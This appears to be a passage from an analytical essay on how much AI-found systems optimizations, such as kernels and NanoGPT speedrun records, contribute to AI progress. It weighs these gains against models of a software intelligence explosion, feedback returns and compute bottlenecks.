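More importantly, most of the speed-up didn't come from systems optimizations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates the number of operations behind each record and attributes only about a 1.1x speed-up to anything other than doing less arithmetic. The rest came from changes to the model or its training, such as Muon, a new method for updating the weights, which large models like Kimi K2 later adopted. These changes produce a different model, so they don't count as systems optimizations.

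The figure of 1.1 times may be somewhat too low. A contributor's post, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, breaks down the fall in the record from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds between July and October 2025. By its rough estimates, changes to the model and its training saved 19 seconds, and engineering saved 9, including 3 from installing FlashAttention-3. That makes the engineering gain 7 or 8% in three months, almost as much as the other post's figure for the whole contest.

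Part of the difference comes from how the changes are classified. One engineering change was a kernel for multiplying a matrix by its own transpose. The result is symmetric, so the kernel calculates half of it and copies the rest, which halves the arithmetic. Under the first post's classification, this would be doing less work rather than using the chip better. Some changes to the model may also have lowered utilization and hidden part of the engineering gains.

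Engineering savings like these can be accidental. In one case, the model had 64 single numbers that set the strength of various connections, and changing their count to 56 or 72 saved about 1.5 seconds. The contributor doesn't fully understand why, but it may be because of how the GPUs read memory.

The contest also began with little left to gain on the systems side, because the original program already used FlashAttention and fused kernels. For the years before the contest, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* compares the roughly $43,000 to $50,000 it cost to train the largest GPT-2 in 2019 with the $672 that the programmer Andrej Karpathy spent on a replica in 2024. By then, chips could do the same arithmetic for about a tenth of the price, and the replica needed about a third as much arithmetic. That leaves a factor of about 2.25 for better use of the chips. According to the post,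 some of its inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

Another estimate puts the past contribution much higher. METR cites an analysis by Parker Whitfill, which found that training GPT-2 became 707 times faster on the same hardware between 2019 and the latest records. He estimates that the arithmetic required fell by about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, which explains a factor of only 27 to 41 over seven years. The remaining factor of roughly 17 to 26 includes gains from FlashAttention and the move to 16-bit numbers. Much of the disagreement is probably about how to classify gains, since a modern chip's speed at 16-bit arithmetic can count as either better hardware or better software.

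### What AI agents have added to the speedruns

METR found four records that the official history credits to an AI system and a human co-contributor. Two are clearly systems optimizations: Intology's Locus fused the steps of the loss calculation into one kernel, and Aster Lab's agent improved how a kernel reads memory. Hiverge's system combined better communication between GPUs with a change to the model. Dualverse's Station changed the training schedule and also found that one of the settings had no effect in compiled code, a bug people had missed for months.

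METR classified none of the four as a deep idea. It doesn't conclude that AI has only shallow ideas, because recent human records look much the same and four cases are too few to tell. It also doesn't know how much the people guided the agents or how many failed attempts they discarded.

Older models had trouble reproducing even known improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents given the program behind one speedrun record could match the next. An agent's score was the share of the human improvement it achieved. For example, if people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent got to 9, it would score 50%. No agent averaged more than 20% without hints, and the best one reached 46% when given pseudocode and written descriptions of the solution.

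In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether an agent's gains accumulate by having it build each record on its own previous program instead of the human one. It achieved about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. Their agents used models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows how errors in one step can spoil the next.

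Newer agents do much better. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps rather than time. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. If that reduction carried over to large models, it would equal between four and five days of growth. The rules allowed changes only to the optimizer and training settings, so none of the reduction was a systems gain.

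In a later test, Prime Intellect denied the agents internet access to see whether they would come up with more ideas of their own. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and all the successful ingredients resembled published ones.

### How much the starting point matters

The largest speed-ups by AI come from programs that nobody had seriously optimized. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* relays Anthropic's claim that Claude could make training code about 52 times faster in April 2026, up from about three times in May 2025. If a developer could make a frontier training run 52 times faster, the gain would be worth about two and a half years of growth.

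A large training run can't become 52 times faster with the same arithmetic, because it already uses too much of its processors' peak speed. Such runs typically reach 20 to 60% of the peak, while a program that speeds up 52-fold must have started below 2%. Claude's 52-fold speedup was on code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, according to Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make that code four times faster. The rise in Claude's speedup from 3-fold to 52-fold is good evidence that it has become much better at optimizing code, but not that it could make its own training 52 times faster.

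Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by Tian Yuandong, reported that its system, which automates the whole research loop, achieved the best results so far on three tests. According to Machine Heart, these were the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar task based on the small chatbot project NanoChat, and SOL-ExecBench, the kernel benchmark that Amazon's agents also worked on. Only SOL-ExecBench is purely about systems optimization. Its PyTorch baseline is stronger than Anthropic's starting code but much weaker than FlashAttention-4. On the other two, changing the model can improve the result as much as a better kernel can, so we can't tell from a record alone how much the systems work contributed.

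### A few changes account for most progress

In the speedruns, progress looks like a long series of small steps. Gundlach and colleagues found that over a longer period and at larger scales, it came mostly from a few large ones. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that language models needed 22,000 times less computation for the same performance in 2023 than in 2012. They trained small models with and without the best-known improvements of that period, and most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

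The improvements also overlapped. The individual gains multiply to 21.7 times, but the measured total gain was 7.9 times. Systems optimizations can likewise overlap. If two of them remove the same delay, the second saves no more time. Combining the gains reported in separate papers will tend to overstate what a developer gets from using them all.

Two changes turned out to matter much more as models grew. One was the replacement of LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, by Transformers. At one quality level, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation, and at a better one 29 times less. The other was a correction to the rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, the estimates are:

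| Change | Saving in computation |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7× |
| All others included | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, because the largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights, and it leaves a factor of 6.5 of the original 22,000 unexplained. A modest error in the measured exponents would change the 352 considerably. The general pattern, that a few changes dominate and yield larger gains at larger scale, is more reliable than the exact share.

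Neither of the two is a systems optimization. Gundlach and colleagues counted only operations, so their method measures no gain from FlashAttention, as they acknowledge. Applying their finding to kernels is therefore an analogy, but a close one, because a change from *N*² to *N* in memory use also helps more as *N* grows, while a tuned kernel gives a speedup of roughly the same few percent at every size.

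Gundlach and colleagues also point out that a change whose benefit grows with scale can look modest or even harmful in a small experiment. This is another reason a search that rewards speed on short inputs may miss a method like FlashAttention.

Dependence on scale also makes extra computation more valuable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which, beyond some point, better algorithms don't improve a model without more training compute. A faster kernel effectively adds compute, so in that case it could help a developer benefit from an existing algorithm that doesn't yet help. Nobody has shown this for a kernel that an AI wrote.

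### Who reaches the ability

A gain can let one developer achieve an ability that another has had for years. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this access effect with three groups: the largest investors, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals.

Suppose the three budgets in the threshold model are $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000, and everyone gets a threefold gain. The middle group can now afford abilities that used to cost between $10 million and $30 million, and individuals can afford those that used to cost between $100,000 and $300,000. The largest investor could already afford all of these. Any ability that was out of everyone's reach before and is affordable now must have cost between $1 billion and $3 billion. A widely shared kernel therefore mostly widens access to abilities rather than unlocking new ones.

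There are exceptions, because developers with large budgets haven't tried everything. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and needed about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3. A small group with an unusual idea could likewise be the first to develop an ability that any large company could have afforded to develop. Cheaper experiments make this more likely, particularly for architectures without fast kernels.

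Some gains also stay mostly with the companies that make them. FlashAttention was open to all from the start, but Google's improved Gemini kernel and Meta's kernels for MTIA mainly benefit those two companies. Pilz and colleagues observe that leading developers have become reluctant to publish their efficiency improvements and that some design their own chips. If AI agents find the best kernels inside such companies, the gains will go first to developers that already have frontier-scale budgets. That makes a new ability somewhat more likely than if a university group had the same gain, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether an optimization contributed to that ability.

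## What does this imply for takeoff arguments that discount efficiency gains?

Takeoff arguments often give little weight to efficiency gains. That is reasonable for most of the optimizations that AI systems have found so far, because they speed up AI research only slightly and the hardware limits further gains. But it would be a mistake to discount an optimization that let researchers run experiments with much less compute or let agents work on longer tasks, because it would speed up the research that produces further gains. Discounting efficiency gains also becomes harder to justify as AI systems take over more of the research.

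These arguments are mostly about a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use this term for AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software on a fixed amount of hardware. Better software lets the same chips do more AI research, which produces still better software. Diminishing returns work against this loop, because researchers usually find the easiest improvements first.

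### How a gain compounds

Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on the software returns, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that doubling the efficiency of their software doubles the research they can do on the same chips. A first doubling of efficiency then leads to *r* further doublings, those lead to *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total number of doublings is

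1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.7, efficiency doubles 3.3 times in total, reaching about 10 times its starting level. In the same way, a 1% gain grows to about 3.4%.

| *r* | A doubling ends at | A 1% gain ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 2× | 1% |
| 0.5 | 4× | 2.0% |
| 0.7 | 10× | 3.4% |
| 0.8 | 32× | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 1,024× | 10.5% |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

These figures compare efficiency with the level it would have reached anyway, and the difference builds up slowly. At *r* = 1, every doubling produces another one. Above 1, each round is larger than the last, so the series diverges. The loop would then take off even without the kernel, and the kernel would only make takeoff happen sooner.

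*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of *r*. The central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, and Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. A value of 0.7 is below all of these central estimates but within the uncertainty of some.

The calculation keeps *r* constant, although returns must fall as a program approaches the limits of the hardware. It also leaves out delays, such as the months that Eth and Davidson expect each new generation of models could take to train. Most importantly, it assumes that research grows in proportion to efficiency. As long as people still do much of the research, a 10% gain in efficiency might raise research output by only about 3%. The strength of the loop is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so a doubling grows to a 2.4-fold gain, and a 1% gain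 grows to 1.3%.

### What effective compute already includes

Forecasts based on effective compute already count efficiency gains. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Under this assumption, a kernel that makes training 10% faster has the same effect as 10% more chips.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It estimates that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so a 1% gain adds about 0.06. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude, so a forecaster who gave a 1% gain a bonus would be counting the gain twice.

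A straight line leaves out thresholds, where a small gain makes something newly possible. Suppose a kernel raises efficiency by 1% and also lets a company train agents for longer tasks, which increases its research output by 30%. At *r* = 0.7, 30% more research yields 20% more efficiency, which the feedback loop compounds to 84%. The 1% gain alone would have grown to only 3.4%. The 30% is invented, but the example shows why crossing a threshold that helps research could matter far more than the efficiency gain that made it possible.

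### The limit set by the hardware

The simplest reason to discount efficiency gains is that a kernel can't exceed its chip's peak speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a kernel running at 50% efficiency, which can at most double in speed, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. The paper therefore predicts "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while AI improves one part of the software, then slows as that part nears its limit.

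A spurt can also end because other parts of the software hold it back. Amdahl's law applies to overall software progress as well as to single programs. If AI improves only one of two processes that training needs, the other soon limits the total gain.

Hardware limits systems optimizations to a small part of the gain needed for a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, defines such an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. A training run at 20% utilization could gain a factor of 5 by using its chips perfectly. The remaining factor of 20,000 would have to come from better architectures, training methods and data.

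The best reply is that a kernel can affect the loop without sustaining it. It can supply the first gain in the series above, and other kinds of research can supply the later ones. Tadepalli's baseline estimate is that AI efficiency at fixed tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a one-off doubling from better kernels would be worth about nine months of progress, which matters if the loop is already close to sustaining itself. But kernels can provide only a few such doublings on any one chip.

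### More copies of the same researcher

Another reason for the discount is that more efficient computation provides more copies of an AI rather than a better one. Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Standard growth models treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

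Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks, none of which can fully make up for another. AI can do a share *α* of them, and people have to do the rest. If a company has *L* human researchers, and its chips can do as much work as *X* researchers on the tasks that AI can handle, its research output is

*R* = [*α*^1.64 ÷ *X*^0.64 + (1 − *α*)^1.64 ÷ *L*^0.64]^−1.56

The exponents follow from Tadepalli's baseline assumption about how well tasks can replace one another. The formula applies until AI can do so many tasks that people have time to help with them. After that, output is *L* + *X*.

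Suppose the chips can do ten times as much work as the human staff. The formula then gives the following increases in research output:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Efficiency rises 1% | Efficiency doubles | AI learns a tenth of the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 11% | 17% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 83% | almost nothing |

Discounting efficiency gains is justified when AI can do only half the research tasks. Human labour then limits output, and AI learning to do a few more tasks helps more than doubling its speed does. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, there is more than enough human labour for the rest and AI labour is scarce, so a faster kernel raises research output almost in proportion to the speedup.

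In Tadepalli's model, a long-run explosion requires each doubling of research input to more than double both efficiency and the ceiling that human-only tasks put on research output. The baseline estimates are 1.07 doublings for efficiency and 3.45 for the ceiling, so both conditions hold, though the one for efficiency only barely does. The uncertainty is large, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for the ceiling.

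Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are poor and come from a period when people did most of the research.

In this model, efficiency means the work an AI does per unit of compute while running, so a faster kernel for generating text raises it directly. That makes the model a strong argument against dismissing such kernels. However, its main estimate of efficiency progress comes from falling prices for open-weight models, adjusted for better hardware. That estimate doesn't separate the effect of faster kernels from the effect of better AI models.

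Eth and Davidson answer the same objection differently. They agree that new abilities have recently added much more to AI's usefulness than making old ones cheaper has. But they point out that a company can use a gain in training efficiency to train a larger model, which tends to have new abilities. The move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly made the same performance cheaper, while other gains went into better models. This reply works for large gains, but a 1% saving allows only a slightly larger model.

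### Whether research is limited by experiments

The strongest general objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers need chips to run experiments, so even a million of them with good ideas would have to wait for results. Epoch AI argues in a blog post, quoted in Forethought's note, that if ideas and experiments complement each other, "any software-driven acceleration could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute".

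The note expresses the objection with a standard economic formula, in which *K* is the compute for experiments, *L* is the amount of research labour and both start at 1:

pace of progress = [½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

If *ρ* is negative, the two inputs complement each other, and unlimited labour can raise the pace only to *K* × 2^(−1/*ρ*). Epoch used a value of about −0.4, based on labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, progress could reach at most about 6 times today's pace, compared with 32 times for a value of −0.2.

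The same formula gives a reason to value efficiency gains. If a kernel lets a company run twice as many experiments on the same chips, *K* effectively doubles, and so does the limit. Forethought similarly argues that better algorithms increase the number of experiments as well as the amount of AI labour. So if experiments are the bottleneck, an optimization that speeds them up is worth more than adding another million AI researchers.

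A sceptic can answer that the important experiments are those nearly as large as the company's biggest training run. Suppose a company has enough research compute for nine such experiments a year. A kernel that makes all its software twice as fast lets it run eighteen of the same size. But if the company also doubles the size of its biggest training run, the important experiments double in size too, and it can again run only nine a year.

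In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested both views with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff from how the ratio of the two changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A company can largely replace one input with the other if the elasticity is above 1, but a shortage of either eventually holds back research if it is below 1.

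| What counts as the second input besides labour | Elasticity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | labour can replace compute |
| Number of near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | labour can't replace experiments |

A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, more AI researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments. An explosion would then require improvements to become easier to find as software advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

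The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. They consist of only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had a single report on how OpenAI divided its compute, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which the second version needs to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. The first version is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed their method, its elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89.

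Forethought's note gives two reasons to doubt that near-frontier experiments are essential. First, researchers may be able to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. Second, algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, reducing the number of possible near-frontier experiments.

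Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest algorithmic gains grew with scale, which weakens the second reason. Much of the progress the note cites may have come from the growth of the largest runs. If so, progress could slow once those runs stop growing, even if researchers ran many more small experiments.

A middle position is that compute accounts for about two thirds of research input and labour for one third. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), this cuts effective returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. But the reduction applies only to extra AI labour. A kernel that speeds up experiments as well as agents increases both inputs, so it would largely avoid the reduction.

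Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40%. He thinks the bottlenecks probably wouldn't block its early stages but could well stop it after efficiency had risen a hundredfold or more.

### Small contributions that run out

Measured contributions by AI have been small so far. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Whitfill and Wu mention this as an example of AI helping with AI research, not as a reason to dismiss that help. If AI did all the research and *r* were 0.7, the total gain would still reach only 3.4%. But one small contribution is weak evidence about the future, because later systems may find more. How quickly the gains run out matters more than the size of any one contribution.

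METR studied this with the NanoGPT speedrun. It estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of paid work, for each 1% of speed-up, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The estimate is very uncertain, partly because most of the time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave each of six AI models an already highly optimized version of the program and up to $10,000.

According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. People's progress slowed much less as spending rose. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to an apple-picking robot that quickly picks the apples it can reach but can't reach higher ones if given more time.

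This is a good reason to discount gains from running the same agents for longer, but a weaker reason to discount gains from better agents, which might find optimizations that current agents miss. The contest was also a hard test, because people had already improved the program 78 times. In the JustGoal experiments, which used kernels with more room for improvement, moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 more than doubled the average speed relative to the reference.

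Agents that speed up their own text generation could create a second feedback loop, because each chip would then do more agent work, some of which could go toward speeding up generation further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds this loop to the main one in its model, so the total could exceed the threshold even if the main loop alone fell short. The speedrun results suggest that the second loop is currently weak, since extra agent work soon stops producing anything. But it would affect a growing part of research. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

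### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also estimates whether the main loop already sustains itself, by multiplying three numbers:

- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, so one doubling of input has gone with about one doubling of efficiency. The return is 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** This is 6.5 points on the Epoch index for each unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute, the same slope that gives 4.5 points per doubling.
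- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the increase in research output for each additional point on the index.

The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. If the first two numbers are 1 and 6.5, an additional point would have to raise research output by at least 15%.

The third number is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's technical staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the paper compares this with early 2025, when studies found no clear benefit. Claude models gained 16 points over this period, which implies a productivity gain of about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56. In the series above, a doubling would grow to about a fivefold gain, and a 1% gain would grow to 2.3%.

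The true effect over this period was probably smaller. The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, according to the paper, and research doesn't speed up as much as staff do if they have to wait for experiments. The calculation also combines a survey about Claude Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and according to the paper, the effect of each point will probably keep growing.

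The conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms improve, for which the paper lists estimates between 1.5 and 10 times a year. If the other numbers stay the same, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5× | 18% |
| 3× (the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 10× | 7% |

At 10 times a year, the estimated 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

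Tadepalli finds the same sensitivity. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth. These results, which look more favourable to an explosion than the 9% estimate, describe what would eventually happen if recent trends continued, whereas the 9% describes how much AI has helped research so far. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could be the main obstacle.

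A kernel that saves 1% has little effect on either result, because the uncertainty about how fast efficiency is growing is many times larger than the gain.

### Which crossings would change the pace

A new ability speeds up the loop directly only if it helps with AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones appear in its condition for accelerating algorithmic progress. A memory saving that lets a model connect the first and last chapters of a novel makes AI more capable without speeding up its progress. But research may speed up if the same saving lets an agent work with an entire codebase and the logs of a month's experiments.

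Abilities that don't directly help research may still speed it up by bringing in revenue that pays for more chips, which allow more experiments and larger training runs. This takes longer than a software loop because companies first have to sell the product and build the data centres.

Running experiments more efficiently matters most when the same gain doesn't also lead to a larger final training run. In the earlier example of an architecture without fast kernels, if AI-written kernels raise utilization from 10% to 40%, a company can run four times as many experiments on such designs. Its main training run stays the same size, so the number of near-frontier experiments rises too. A mediocre kernel for an untested design could therefore speed up research more than a slightly faster version of FlashAttention.

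Longer-running agents could have an even larger effect. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Based on 96 tasks that METR timed with professionals, Tadepalli estimates that doubling this length would let AI take over 60% of the work that still requires people. In the earlier example, with ten times as much AI labour as human labour, AI's share of the work would rise from 50% to about 80% and research output would become 2.3 times as large, compared with an 11% increase in output from doubling the same AI's efficiency.

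That estimate assumes that AI research divides into long and short tasks as METR's test set does, which nobody has confirmed. But it shows why the time agents need for practice is an important limit. If faster generation made it feasible to train agents on week-long tasks, the main benefit would be the additional tasks they could do, not the lower cost of generating text.

An optimization could also raise *r* itself, by helping AI get more progress out of the same amount of research. Raising *r* from 0.7 to 0.8 would increase the final effect of a doubling from 10 times to 32 times, and when *r* is close to 1, even a small increase could determine whether the series settles. A kernel is unlikely to raise *r* directly, because it reduces the compute that research needs without improving the ideas. It could raise *r* indirectly by making it practical to train a model that is better at choosing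 experiments. Tadepalli's model treats skill beyond that of the best human researchers only as greater efficiency, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about what to try next.
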